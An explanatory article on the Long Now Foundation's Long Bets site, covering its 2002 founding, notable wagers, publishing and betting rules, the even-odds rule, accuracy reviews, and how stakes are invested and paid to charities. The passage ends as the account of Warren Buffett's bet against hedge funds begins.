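# Long Bets: how the Long Now Foundation's public wagers began and how they work

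## How Long Bets began

Long Bets is a public online register of long-term predictions and wagers. Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly started it in 2002, and the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, runs it. Anyone can submit a prediction, which is a dated claim about the future with a written argument. When a challenger disputes the claim and both sides pay in equal stakes, the prediction becomes a bet. The money goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Kelly's *The Million Dollar Long Bet* describes the largest wager the site had taken by 2008, a million-dollar bet by the investor Warren Buffett that hedge funds, after fees, would not beat an ordinary stock index over ten years.

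### The foundation and the founders

The Long Now Foundation grew out of an email conversation that the computer scientist Danny Hillis began in 1994 about a clock meant to run for millennia. According to the foundation's *Timeline*, Brand incorporated the group in 1996 as Clock/Library, and it took its present name the next year. The mechanical clock, which is under construction inside a mountain in west Texas and designed to run for 10,000 years, is still the foundation's most visible project. The foundation writes years with five digits, so 2002 becomes 02002. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the extra zero reminds people of the time scale the foundation works on and avoids the trouble that four-digit dates will cause in the year 10,000.

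Brand had created the Whole Earth Catalog in the 1960s and later founded the Well, an early online community. Kelly was a founding editor of the technology magazine Wired and had worked with Brand for years. Both sat on Long Now's founding board of eight, and Kelly names the two of them as the founders of Long Bets. Alexander Rose's name often appears beside theirs. Long Now hired him in 1997 as its first employee, to manage the clock project, and he went on to lead the foundation for about a quarter of a century. The foundation's online biography, *Alexander Rose*, credits him with founding some of its other ventures but only with having "facilitated" Long Bets, so he was one of the site's later managers rather than one of its founders.

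### Why register a forecast?

Wired introduced Long Bets in its May 2002 issue. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002), the feature in that issue, described the problem that Brand and Kelly wanted to fix. Forecasters risk nothing when they make a forecast, and hardly anyone checks it later. People remember the few forecasts that came true, mostly because the forecasters bring them up again to claim credit.

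If twenty commentators each name a different year for the next market crash, one of them may well be right, and the public will hear about that forecast again but never about the other nineteen. A reputation built this way is very weak evidence of skill. Long Bets was supposed to record each prediction publicly before anyone knew the result, with a name and some money attached, and to keep the failures on view along with the successes.

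Scientists had long made similar bets among themselves. In an essay within the Wired feature, Kelly described how Johannes Kepler bet a rival astronomer in 1600 that he could work out the orbit of Mars in eight days, but took five years. Theorists at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center had filled 33 pages of a lab notebook with about 60 wagers, the earliest from 1985. Staff at Bell Labs in New Jersey kept a betting book for several decades, until the only copy disappeared in 1990. That loss is probably the essay's best argument for what Brand and Kelly went on to build, since a fifty-year wager needs a record-keeper that will last as long, and Long Now already aimed to be a very long-lived institution.

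### Two earlier wagers

Kelly's essay relied most on two bets that Long Bets never held. The first ended twelve years before the site opened, and the second was a private bet between Kelly and an opponent.

In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who was sure that natural resources would become scarce and expensive, bet the economist Julian Simon that the prices of five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) would rise over ten years. According to Kelly, prices had fallen by almost half by 1990, and Simon won easily. In 2002 Kelly wrote that nothing Simon ever published had affected the culture as much, and that the bet had transformed the environmental movement by casting doubt on the idea of scarcity. In 2008 he went further, writing that Simon's win "essentially eradicated" the scarcity argument from environmental debate. He offered no evidence for either claim, and both times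 he was promoting a site that depends on the idea that public wagers change minds.

It is also easy to read too much into Simon's win, because the bet compared prices at only two dates. Metal prices move with recessions and new mines as well as with long-run scarcity, so a ten-year comparison depends a good deal on its starting year, and the same terms applied to a different decade could have favored Ehrlich. Ehrlich was wrong about the 1980s, but determining whether resources are growing scarcer requires many decades of prices.

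Kelly made the second bet himself. Levy (2021), in *Has Tech Destroyed Society*, dates it to March 6, 1995, when Kelly went to the Greenwich Village apartment of the author Kirkpatrick Sale for an interview. Sale, a self-described neo-Luddite, had just written a book predicting that society would collapse "within not more than a few decades." Kelly asked for a date. Sale had never set one, according to Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly's 25-year bet with a neo-Luddite has been decided* (2021), and the two men settled on the end of 2020, with $1,000 at stake. In the Wired essay Kelly listed the three disasters that Sale expected to converge by then:

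- a collapse of the global currency system
- significant warfare between rich and poor
- environmental problems bad enough to make whole continents unlivable

The judge was William Patrick, who had edited books by both men. On December 31, 2020, Patrick emailed them his ruling, which Kelly later posted. In it, Patrick described his method as that of "an originalist," working closely from the words of the wager. He thought two terms mattered most, "not even close" and "convergence," and scored the disasters one at a time.

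Patrick ruled that Kelly had won the bet. Rad Geek People's Daily's *He Can Only Be Classified As A Cad* (2021) quotes Sale telling Levy, "I cannot accept that I lost." Sale argued that the run of disasters had brought the world much closer to his prediction. Kelly replied that this had been a gentleman's bet and that Sale could only be called a cad. A commenter on Boing Boing's forum, who had read Levy's article, wrote that Sale also refused to make the $1,000 charitable contribution Kelly had asked for. Levy thought both men had taken extreme positions, with Sale underrating human ingenuity and Kelly overlooking how recklessly technology companies would use their power.

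Some of this quarrel came from the bet's terms. The bettors had not defined how near to collapse counts as "close" or how much fighting makes a war "significant." Patrick had to do so twenty-five years later, when each bettor had a reason to dispute the definitions. Kelly nevertheless considered the bet a success well before it ended. He wrote in 2002 that it had forced both sides to refine their beliefs and had put their reputations at risk. Hart (2022), in *Warren Buffett gambled on our future online and won $2 million*, reports that Kelly called the bet the inspiration for Long Bets.

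### The launch in 2002

Long Now says work on Long Bets began in 2001. The site was live by March 25, 2002, when Finney (2002) described it to a mailing list in *Long Bets Foundation*. Techdirt posted a notice about it the next day, *Betting Cash On Predictions*. Brand and Kelly presented Long Bets in the second week of April at the Commonwealth Club, a public lecture forum in San Francisco. The blog post *Kevin Kelly and Stewart Brand on the Long Now*, written the day after, identified accountability and continuity as the main ideas.

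All of these accounts use the name Long Bets Foundation. William Brand, who happens to share Stewart Brand's surname, covered the story for the Oakland Tribune. Kelly told the reporter that the new body was a federally registered nonprofit and had to survive long enough to see the bets resolved (Brand, 2002, *Charities sure winners from nonprofit's long shots*).

Hart reports that two grants from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos paid for the launch. Hart was writing twenty years later and gives no amounts or dates, and neither the Wired feature nor the Tribune article names a funder, so the grants are plausible but thinly documented. The site needed a donor because its own income was to be half of the investment growth on the stakes, and the seven bets in Wired totaled only $40,000. At 5 percent annual growth, the site's share would have been $1,000 a year. Money was still short in January 2017,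 when a Long Now Foundation status note listed Long Bets among projects on "life support," which the foundation paid for from general funds or occasional small grants.

Baer and colleagues presented the seven opening bets as follows.

| Subject | Claim | For | Against | Stake per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | Airline passengers will routinely fly in pilotless planes by 2030 | Craig Mundie, Microsoft | Eric Schmidt, Google | $1,000 |
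| Publishing | By 2010, shops will print more than half of all books sold worldwide on demand | Jason Epstein, formerly of Random House | Vint Cerf, WorldCom | $1,000 |
| Artificial intelligence | A computer will pass the Turing test, by passing for human in a typed conversation, by 2029 | Ray Kurzweil, inventor and author | Mitchell Kapor, founder of Lotus | $10,000 |
| Astronomy | The universe will eventually stop expanding | Danny Hillis, Applied Minds | Nathan Myhrvold, Intellectual Ventures | $1,000 |
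| Software | By 2012, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* will both have called Russia the world leader in software development | Esther Dyson, EDventure Holdings | Bill Campbell, Intuit | $5,000 |
| News | By 2007, weblogs will outrank the *New York Times* site in Google searches on the top five news stories | Dave Winer, Userland | Martin Nisenholtz, New York Times Digital | $1,000 |
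| Sports | American men will take soccer's World Cup before Boston's Red Sox next take baseball's World Series | Mike Elliott, *Time* | Ted Danson, actor | $1,000 |

Two of the seven bets, one on the universe and one on sports, had no end date. The sports bet was also an odd fit for the rule that a subject must matter to society or science. Stewart Brand defended it to the Tribune as a bet on globalization, since Elliott argued that immigration would make the United States good at soccer.

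Three more predictions in the feature had no challenger yet. The science writer John Horgan predicted that no unified theory of physics would have won a Nobel Prize by 2020. The astrophysicist Martin Rees expected bioterror or a biological accident to cause a million casualties in a single event by the same year. Peter Schwartz, a futurist, claimed that at least one person born in 2000 would still be alive in 2150. Melody Haller, who was in the audience at the Commonwealth Club, told William Brand that she would raise the money to bet against Schwartz. By September she had done so, and *Wanna Bet?* (Harmon, 2002) listed theirs as the longest bet on the site.

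Unlike Haller, most of the early bettors were technology executives or well-known authors, and several already had ties to the founders. Hillis, Dyson and Schwartz had sat with Brand and Kelly on Long Now's founding board, and an early Long Now project list names Kapor as a sponsor of the foundation's digital archive. The bettors' fame brought the site press coverage, but they were a poor sample of forecasters.

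Sources differ on how many bets the site opened with. Wired advertised seventeen participants, which fits seven bets and three open predictions. Long Now's timeline lists 20 high-profile bets at the start, but that number may include predictions nobody had yet challenged. In September 2002, Harmon counted 11 bets and more than 20 predictions still open.

### From separate foundation to Long Now project

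In 2002, Finney and Harmon both called the Long Bets Foundation a spin-off of Long Now, and as late as September Harmon described Brand and Kelly as its heads. Their accounts contradict Hart, who describes Long Bets as a Long Now project from the start.

Long Now most likely took over the duties of the separate Long Bets Foundation between September 2002 and May 2005. On a home page that advertises a seminar for Friday, May 13, a date that fits 2005, Long Now wrote that "we now have lower betting minimums, voting, and discussions" on the Long Bets site. In June 2006 a Long Now research fellow, who wrote *Prediction will eat itself* (2006), was working on Long Bets. The rules that Long Bets later published give Long Now the duties that Wired had assigned to the Long Bets Foundation, including holding the stakes and ruling on disputed results. It is unclear how the takeover happened in law,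 and Long Now's timeline has no entry for the separate foundation. The change mattered to bettors such as Schwartz and Haller, whose bet runs to 2150. The organization they made it with had handed over its duties before the bet was four years old.

### What the founders hoped to learn

Stewart Brand told the Tribune that the overall goal was to improve long-term thinking. He said the founders had wanted a minimum term of 20 years, although the published rules required only two. Kelly hoped that a good question might influence public policy as well as predict it. In 2008 he stated more formally that the site should make people answerable for their predictions, encourage them to think further ahead, and sharpen the logic of forecasting by recording the reasons on each side.

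The Wired feature added an aim that is easier to check. Over time, people were supposed to learn from the record which kinds of claims are easiest to forecast and which kinds of people are most reliably right. In the first week, Finney saw a problem with this: a bet at even odds shows only that one person thought the claim more likely than not and another thought it less likely. Someone who is 55 percent confident makes the same bet as someone who is 95 percent confident, so readers of the record cannot tell a cautious forecaster from a reckless one. Finney wanted the site to run a prediction market beside each bet, where the public could trade on the outcome and the price would estimate its probability.

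The 2006 research fellow doubted prediction itself, calling it "an inherently limited, and often erroneous, if not dangerous" way to approach the future. The fellow hoped that a second version of Long Bets would draw people in with forecasts and then get them to discuss which futures they wanted. The case rested partly on the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had tested 30,000 predictions from 300 experts and found them only slightly better than random guessing and worse than simple extrapolation. Tetlock also tried to find out who forecasts well, and the size of his study suggests how much data that takes. By comparison, Long Bets had 11 bets after its first summer, several of them decades from a result.

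## How a prediction is published and becomes a bet

Most predictions on Long Bets never become bets. Publishing a prediction requires an argument, $50 and the foundation's approval. The foundation must also approve any bet that follows.

### Publishing a prediction

Anyone can read the site, but people must register, free of charge and under their real names, to predict, vote or comment. In its rules, Long Bets describes using real names as part of taking responsibility for an opinion, and it removes votes cast under false names. The predictor writes a claim that comes due at least two years later and argues why the subject is important and why the claim will prove right. The argument should set out a theory of how the world will develop, so that readers can later compare the reasoning with events as well as check the result.

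The foundation charges the $50 fee only if it accepts the prediction. In return, it promises to keep the prediction, its votes and its discussion online permanently.

The subject of a prediction must be important to society or science, "directly or indirectly," and the word "indirectly" seems to let in almost any subject. In a 2004 blog post called *Long Bets*, Eugene Wei considered challenging a published prediction that the actor Brooke Shields would receive the Kennedy Center Honors, an American lifetime award for performers, within fifteen years.

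Baer and colleagues reported a minimum bet of $1,000 at the launch, which the foundation later cut to $200 from each side. Sources differ on who could take part. The launch rules allowed members of the public, and the later rules require only registration. But a blogger wrote in *Long Bets* (August 2013) that only current members of the Long Now Foundation could make predictions. The foundation may have tried such a restriction for a while, or the blogger may have confused registered users with paying members.

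Once a prediction is up, each registered user can vote on it once. The vote stays on the record under the user's name, and the user cannot change it later. Voting had begun by August 2004, when the blog post *banking on the future* (2004) reported that 53 percent of voters disagreed with Mitchell Kapor's claim that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. (Wired had printed this bet the other way round, with Ray Kurzweil's positive claim first. On the site, Kapor is the predictor and Kurzweil the challenger.)

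Like an even-odds bet, a vote does not show how confident the person was. Voters also cannot change their votes, which makes a tally harder to interpret as it ages, because an opinion from 2004 counts as much as one from 2024.

### From a challenge to a bet

A challenger has to write a counter-argument. The predictor then decides whether to accept the challenger, and the two negotiate the stakes. Some pairs arrive with a bet already worked out and skip this stage. After the foundation approves the bet, both sides pay their stakes in full, sign an agreement with the foundation, and each name a charity. The predictor pays $50 less than the challenger, to allow for the publication fee.

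The Long Now Foundation's *long bets 02013 update* (2013) invites readers who doubt a prediction to "Challenge it and produce a Bet." This summary of the process does not mention that the predictor can refuse, a right that has caused much of the criticism of the site.

The bettors also have to agree on detailed terms, which are often much narrower than the claim. Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, predicted that no discovery or disclosure of alien visits to Earth, "as confirmed by major scientific institutions and government agencies," would occur by the end of 2030. The Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb took the other side. According to Skeptic, the terms are that Loeb wins if at least two of three institutions affirm such a discovery: NASA, the National Science Foundation and the American Astronomical Society. The $1,000 goes to the Galileo Project Foundation whoever wins.

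A prediction can be published years before anyone bets against it. Martin Rees published his claim about a biological disaster in 2002, and the psychologist Steven Pinker bet against it in 2017. By then, the wording had been changed to include a six-month window starting no later than December 31, 2020.

### Bet 601

The shortest complete example on the site began in 2011, when Jeremy Keith, a web developer, predicted that the web address of his own prediction would no longer work in eleven years. Matthew Haughey, the founder of the community website MetaFilter, challenged him. The stakes were $1,000, probably $500 from each man, since the site generally shows the combined sum.

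On their bet's page, Keith and Haughey (2011) both argued from experience of the web. Keith wrote that links decay in practice, despite an old rule of Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, that good addresses do not change. The longer a document has been online, the less likely it is to be where it started, and Keith thought eleven years was probably too long, though he would love to be wrong. Haughey replied that the web was more than twenty years old and that anyone with moderate technical knowledge could now keep an address working. His own oldest sites were almost 13 years old, and their original addresses still led to the right pages.

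Keith named the Bletchley Park Trust, which looks after Britain's wartime codebreaking center, as his charity. Haughey named the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages.

The test covered a single day, February 22, 2022, from 00:01 to 23:59 Coordinated Universal Time. Haughey would win if someone who typed the original address into a browser or a command-line tool, or followed a link to it, received a web page that still contained the text of the prediction. An automatic redirect to a page with the text would also count. Otherwise, Keith would win.

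The page was still there, and Haughey won. The clause on redirects may have prevented an argument, because without it Keith could have said that the original address was gone. Links on the site now use "https" and drop the "www," so a browser that starts from the 2011 address probably has to follow a redirect. The terms do not cover a site that fails for an hour in the middle of the day.

Haughey's win is weak evidence about the web in general. Keith's argument was about ordinary pages, but the bet tested a single page run by an organization that exists to make things last and that knew people would be checking. The foundation could also have decided the result by moving or deleting the page.

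### How far ahead a bet can run

The rules set no maximum length, and Business Insider found one still-unchallenged prediction with nearly 1,000 years left. The two-year minimum runs from the day two people make the bet, so no one can challenge a prediction with less than two years left, though it stays on the site.

In the bet between Peter Schwartz and Melody Haller, which runs to 2150, Schwartz needs somebody born in 2000 to reach about 150. When he made the claim, the longest human life on record was that of Jeanne Calment, who died in France in 1997 at 122. Schwartz argued that medicine would soon intervene in aging itself. He also said that average lifespan had risen from about 45 to 85 in a century and that a second doubling would take it to 170, which made his claim "actually conservative." The second argument is poor, since average lifespan rose largely because fewer people died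 young, and that is little evidence of how old the oldest people can get.

The biologists Steven Austad and Jay Olshansky had privately made almost the same wager, also ending on January 1, 2150. They planned for a panel to judge the result and for the winner's heirs to collect the money. In Schwartz and Haller's bet, Long Now will judge the result and a charity will collect.

Danny Hillis bet Nathan Myhrvold, with no end date, that the universe will eventually stop expanding. Astronomers had reported in 1998 that the expansion was speeding up, and Hillis suspected a mistake in the long chain of inference behind that result. He suggested that light might lose energy over great distances, which would throw off astronomers' measurements of how fast galaxies are receding. He also thought that a bet against the consensus in cosmology would have won at any time in the past. Myhrvold answered that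 astronomers had found only a tenth of the dark matter it would take to pull the universe back together.

No observation could win this bet for Myhrvold, because the prediction includes the word "eventually" and a universe that is still expanding in a trillion years could stop later. Hillis could in principle be proved right, but only long after both charities have ceased to exist. His charity is the Long Now Foundation, an awkward choice now that the foundation rules on disputed bets. Unless one of the men concedes, the bet can at most preserve their 2002 arguments for later cosmologists to read.

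### Why the odds are always even

The even-odds rule limits who can bet with whom. If each side puts in $100, a predictor who gives the claim a probability *p* has an expected net gain of $100 × *p* − $100 × (1 − *p*), or $100 × (2*p* − 1). This is positive only if *p* is above 50 percent. By the same reasoning, the challenger expects to gain only if they give the claim a probability below 50 percent.

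With equal stakes, two people who give a prediction a 60 and a 40 percent chance of coming true can bet against each other. Two people at 60 and 100 percent disagree by twice as much, but they cannot bet because both would want to be the predictor. They could bet with uneven stakes. If the person who is certain put up $80 against $20, the other would expect to gain 0.40 × $80 − 0.60 × $20, or $20.

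The rule excludes many disagreements about unlikely events, which are often the important ones. In August 2026, five people used the social network X to agree a bet on whether US economic output per person, after inflation, would grow by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on growth that fast, and the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. At these 4:1 odds, the first side expects to gain if it puts the chance above 20 percent, and the second if it puts the chance below that. On Long Bets, with equal stakes, MacAskill's side would have had to think such growth more likely than not.

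The foundation's stated reason is that "Odds-making is for gamblers, not the game here." It adds that a plain win or loss forces bettors to word their terms clearly. This is a good reason to forbid partial wins, but it does not support equal stakes, since the growth bet will also end in a plain win or loss.

Equal stakes have the advantage of being simple. In Econlib's *I'm sure that a Democrat will win in 2008*, the economist Bryan Caplan considered why people insist on them even in private bets. People may regard any other split as unfair, or 1:1 may be the easiest place to settle. They might also be bargaining for a better deal, but Caplan thought that holding out for even odds usually prevents the bet from happening.

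There is a way round the rule. Kaufman's *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019), a blog post mainly about the cost of betting on the site, used the example of a claim that horses will talk within ten years. A commenter suggested adding a lottery to the claim: either horses will talk, or the last two digits of the Dow Jones stock index will fall between 00 and 45. Those digits are close to random, and 46 of the 100 possible endings qualify. If *p* is the chance of talking horses, the chance that the combined claim comes true is

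*p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.46

Someone who gives talking horses a 10 percent chance gets 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.46, or 51.4 percent, for the combined claim and can be the predictor, while someone who gives them 1 percent gets 46.5 percent and can be the challenger. The dividing line is about 7.4 percent, and a different range of digits would move it. For likely events, the claim can use "and" instead. If the claim is that the event happens and the digits fall between 00 and 62, someone who gives the event a 60 percent chance gets 37.8 percent and someone who is certain of it gets 63 percent, so these two can also bet.

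The arithmetic is right, but the bet loses most of its value as a record. If horses never talk, the predictor still wins 46 percent of the time, and in those cases the record will show a winner who was wrong about horses. The expected gains are also small, about 3 percent of the stake for the predictor and 7 percent for the challenger. And the foundation would have to approve a claim that depends nearly half on a lottery, which seems unlikely given its view of odds-making.

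### Activity and accuracy by 2017

The fullest outside count of the site's bets and predictions is in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* by Gwern Branwen, a writer who had more than 2,000 scored forecasts on another site. Branwen went through all of them in early 2017 to see whether betting on Long Bets was a good way to raise money for charity.

Branwen found 29 bets, 9 of which had finished. The 29 bets average just under two a year since the launch, but most were made in the first few years. Only about ten were made after 2005, or 0.8 a year. There were also about 207 predictions with no opponent, many of which had already expired.

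More than three times as many expired predictions had proved false as true. At least half should have come true if the predictors thought their claims more likely than not and judged the chances well. Branwen concluded that the predictors were systematically overconfident and that someone could have profited by blindly betting against all of them. However, Branwen alone judged the results and skipped the hardest cases. Some predictors may also have paid $50 to publicize an idea they never thought more likely than not, since nobody required them to bet on it.

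Branwen then tried to place some bets, with $1,200 set aside and the Against Malaria Foundation as the charity. The four challenges went out between April 24 and May 16, 2017, to people who had predicted that:

- the technology to "fax" physical objects would exist by 2020
- self-replicating manufacturing machines would be commonplace by 2020
- urban and vertical farms would replace 10 percent of Chicago's city produce by 2020
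- Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, would be found guilty in court or flee the country by 2020

The predictor in the Erdogan case expressed interest within three days and began negotiating new terms. Branwen reports that "few or none" of the challenges were accepted. Four attempts are too few to estimate how often predictors refuse, but the result was poor given that Branwen considered the claims almost certain to fail.

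### Weak claims and unanswered challenges

Branwen's second complaint was about which predictions the foundation approves. Branwen assessed 65 predictions as possible targets and gave 19 of them a probability of zero. These included claims that quantum field theory would drop out of the standard model of particle physics by 2025 and that the apostrophe would have effectively vanished from American English by 2030. Another published prediction is that a particle collider will destroy the Earth within ten years. Econlib's *A betting arena* (2010) called it the silliest on the site, since winning would mean nothing. Branwen sent the foundation a list of predictions to remove, and it replied that it would keep the list in mind if it ever updated the site.

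The foundation may still have been stricter than this suggests. Long Bets numbers its entries, and the highest number in Branwen's list is 726, but the site showed only about 236 bets and predictions. Unless the numbering has gaps for some other reason, most submissions were turned down or never paid for. Some of the published predictions were good. One predictor claimed that *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that protected abortion rights, would not reach its fiftieth anniversary. Branwen put the chance at 33 percent, and the court overturned the ruling in 2022, seven months before the anniversary.

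Jess Riedel had already complained about unanswered challenges in a March 2010 comment on the Econlib post. Riedel had challenged someone and heard nothing back, and pointed out that predictors pay their $50 and then "have no obligation to accept any challenge bets."

In the discussion of *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, the programmer who wrote the site's original software defended the site against Kaufman's argument about money, while stressing that this was not an official view. The programmer said that people rarely make a long bet to maximize a donation, and that they want a clear public test of two opposing views. Warren Buffett's bet against hedge funds had provided one, and had been in the news off and on for more than ten years.

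A commenter replied that the site undermines this purpose when a predictor turns down a willing challenger and the site leaves the prediction up without noting the refusal. The commenter also called the Buffett bet a highly unusual example. In the same discussion, Branwen argued that the even-odds rule "sabotages" all of the site's goals.

The point about refusals seems right, and the programmer's defense does not answer it. When the site opened, Wired suggested that readers could learn something even from a prediction nobody contested, because the lack of takers would show how certain the claim seemed. Readers can infer this only if the site shows when a predictor has refused to bet. It currently does not, so a claim that everyone believes looks the same on the page as one whose author would not bet $200 on it.

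Branwen proposed that predictors pay the minimum stake when they publish. They would then have little reason to avoid a challenger, and if none appeared by the end date, the money would go to the predictor's charity anyway. But publishing would cost at least $200 instead of $50, on a site that was already attracting very few new predictions. Showing each refused challenge next to the prediction would fix most of the problem at no cost to predictors.

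## Where the stakes go

Both stakes are legally gifts to the Long Now Foundation, so neither bettor gets the money back. US taxpayers can deduct their stakes immediately, whoever wins. The foundation invests the money until the bet ends, keeps half of the growth, and sends the stakes and the other half to the winner's charity.

### Why charities collect the winnings

Stewart Brand originally planned to pay the stakes to the winning bettor rather than to a charity. In May 2001 he emailed Long Now's board about a wager on electric cars that Peter Schwartz had almost made that day. The foundation's article *How Warren Buffett Won His Multi-Million Dollar Long Bet* reprints the email, in which Brand proposed a "holding service" for such bets. Long Now would hold the stakes, take a maintenance fee, and pay the rest to the winner. If the bettors could not agree on who had won, they would split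 the money. If Long Now could find only one of them, that person would win by default, and if it could find neither, it would eventually keep the stakes.

The plan changed because of gambling law. Kelly wrote in 2008 that the money goes to charities "to avoid laws against wagering." The foundation's article overstates the law when it calls betting for money illegal throughout the United States, since many states license casinos and run lotteries. But two people who publicly bet cash against each other could well break the law where they live. On Long Bets, the winner gets only the right to choose which charity receives the money.

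Both sides of a bet sign the Bettor's Agreement. Long Bets says the agreement is meant to protect the foundation's longevity, given the financial interests and intellectual quarrels that bets involve and US laws against private gambling. The obvious danger is a lawsuit from a loser or a loser's heirs, which could ruin a small nonprofit that has promised to look after bets for a century or more.

The foundation warns that it "cannot legally guarantee" that the money will reach the winner's charity. It doesn't say why, but the tax deduction is probably the reason. Donors can generally deduct a gift only if they give up control of it, so the foundation has to own the stakes outright and treat the choice of charity as a request. The foundation adds that it has a strong motive to pay because the public can see how each bet ends, though this is less reassuring for a $400 bet that ends in 2090 than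 for a famous one.

A US charity chosen to receive the stakes should have the tax authorities' approval, and foreign charities are also eligible. Some bets will outlast their chosen charities. When a bet ends, a living winner can switch to a different charity if the original has closed or changed, or if the winner has lost interest in it. The loser has no say, despite having put up half of the stakes. If the winner has died, the money goes to the original charity unless it has disappeared or changed radically, in which case the foundation may pick the charity it considers closest to the winner's intentions.

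### The Farsight Fund

According to the rules, the stakes go into a long-term portfolio called the Farsight Fund, which is invested in "Endowments," a mutual fund managed by Capital Research and Management Company. The rules still named this fund in April 2026, but the information seems to be about fifteen years out of date.

Endowments, a fund for nonprofits, had two portfolios, one for growth and income and one for bonds (Endowments, *Statement of Additional Information*, 2005). On April 1, 2011, the growth and income portfolio merged into Capital U.S. Equity Fund, and Endowments (2011) called its report on the months before the merger its final one. The rules do not specify what replaced Endowments or which portfolio held the stakes before then.

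The choice of portfolio would have made a large difference. The growth and income portfolio gained 23.93 percent in 2009 but averaged only 1.80 percent a year over the five years through 2009, according to Endowments. It lost 18.19 percent in the last quarter of 2008 alone. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, Branwen called the site's investments "ultra-conservative" and guessed that they returned 3 percent a year. That description fits the bond portfolio much better than the growth and income portfolio.

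The foundation told Branwen in 2017 that it planned to review the Farsight Fund's performance publicly at the end of that year. No such review seems to have appeared. People considering a bet today therefore cannot look up what the foundation will invest their money in or what the fund has earned.

The charities are probably in little danger, because the sums are small. In early 2017 the unfinished bets, apart from Buffett's, totaled $41,800 before any investment returns. ProPublica's *Long Now Foundation* lists total assets of $20.6 million for 2023, so the foundation could presumably cover a loss. Still, the reporting is poor for a project that exists to hold people to what they said.

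### When a bet beats a donor-advised fund

A donor-advised fund is a simple alternative to a bet for someone who wants to give to charity later. This account takes a tax-deductible gift now, invests it, and pays it to charities later on the donor's advice. In *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, Kaufman calculated how sure of winning a bettor must be to expect a bet to raise more for their charity than such an account would.

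Suppose each side stakes $1 and investments return *r* a year for *t* years. Each dollar grows to

*G* = (1 + *r*)^*t*

The two stakes together grow to 2*G*, of which 2*G* − 2 is growth. If the foundation takes its half, *G* − 1, when the bet ends, the winner's charity gets

2*G* − (*G* − 1) = 1 + *G*

In a donor-advised fund with no fees, the bettor's own dollar would have grown to *G*. A bettor whose chance of winning is *p* expects the bet to send *p* × (1 + *G*) to the charity, which is more than *G* only if

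*p* > *G* / (1 + *G*)

At a 7 percent return, a dollar becomes $1.97 in ten years. With $1,000 stakes, the winner's charity then gets $2,967, compared with $1,967 from the account, so a bettor needs to be 66 percent sure of winning to break even. After about 16 years, each dollar has tripled and the break-even probability is 75 percent.

The required confidence rises with the length of the bet because winning always adds exactly $1 per dollar staked, compared with the account, while losing costs the charity the whole of *G*, which keeps growing.

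The rules leave it unclear whether the foundation takes its half at the end or every year. If it takes half each year, a 7 percent return compounds at only 3.5 percent, and after *t* years the charity gets 2 × 1.035^*t*. After about 21 years this is less than 1.07^*t*, so even a bettor who was certain to win would do better with the account. In Branwen's version, the stakes earn 3 percent and money elsewhere earns 7 percent, so the bet falls behind after about 18 years.

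The table gives the longest bet, in years, that breaks even under each assumption.

| Chance of winning | Half taken at the end | Half taken every year | Branwen's 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 75% | 16 | 12 | 11 |
| 90% | 32 | 18 | 15 |
| 99% | 68 | 21 | 18 |
| 100% | no limit | 21 | 18 |

Kaufman's figures match the first column except at 99 percent, where the post gives 75 years instead of 68.

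For a ten-year bet, the timing of the foundation's share matters little. The break-even probability is 66 percent if the foundation takes half the growth at the end and 70 percent if it takes half each year. The timing matters much more for Schwartz and Haller's bet, which runs for about 147 years. At a 7 percent annual return, the winner's charity would get about $20,900 for each dollar staked per side if the foundation waits until the end, but about $314 if it takes its share every year. Nobody should count on 7 percent for that long, but the gap is wide enough that the foundation ought to say which method it uses.

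The foundation also takes half of the nominal growth, so it would collect something even if the stakes only kept up with inflation. Kaufman's earlier blog post, jefftk's *Long Term Bets* (2019), considered a 30-year bet with 2 percent inflation and a 4 percent return above inflation, in which the foundation would end up with 41 percent of the money. Kaufman suggested that a trusted friend could instead invest the stakes and give everything to the winner's charity, and offered to be that friend.

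### What bettors get in return

The site's original programmer did not dispute Kaufman's arithmetic but thought that bettors want a public test more than a large donation. In the discussion of *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, the programmer added that many bettors probably see the foundation's share as a second donation to a cause they like, whereas Kaufman had counted it as worth nothing. A donor-advised fund would not judge the bet and would be unlikely to agree to hold $1,000 for 150 years. Someone who mainly wants to help a charity should probably give it the money now.

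This seems right about most bettors' motives, but it does not explain why the foundation's share should grow so much with the length of the bet. Judging a bet after forty years should not cost many times as much as judging it after ten. As Kaufman pointed out, it is also odd for a group that promotes long-term thinking to penalize long bets.

Another commenter noticed that Kaufman's formula leaves out the opponent's money, so it is right only if the bettor sees no value in the opponent's charity. Suppose a bettor thinks both charities are equally good, and both sides would otherwise have used donor-advised funds. Without the bet, the charities would get 2*G* between them. With it, the winner's charity gets 1 + *G*. Together the charities lose *G* − 1, which the foundation keeps, so this bettor gains nothing by betting unless the foundation's own work is worth the difference.

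### Buffett against the hedge funds

Warren Buffett and his opponents avoided the foundation's usual share by paying it a fixed sum instead. In May 2006, at the annual meeting of his company, Berkshire Hathaway, Buffett had offered to bet anyone that a fund tracking the S&P 500 index of large US companies would beat a group of hedge funds the challenger chose, over ten years and after fees. Nobody accepted, and Buffett began to say that this must mean he was right.

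Ted Seides, of the New York investment firm Protégé Partners, read one of these remarks and wrote to Buffett in July 2007. *Buffett's big bet* (Loomis, 2008) describes the negotiations that followed. Carol Loomis, who covered the bet for Fortune, was a friend of Buffett's and edited his letters to shareholders. Seides suggested a stake of $100,000, Buffett's annual salary. Buffett replied that at his age he would not complicate his estate for less than $500,000. This was too much for Seides alone, so Protégé made the bet as a firm.

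Protégé ran funds of hedge funds, which spread their clients' money across many hedge funds. It chose five funds of funds for the bet and never made their names public. The bet compared their average return with that of a Vanguard S&P 500 index fund from the start of 2008 to the end of 2017.

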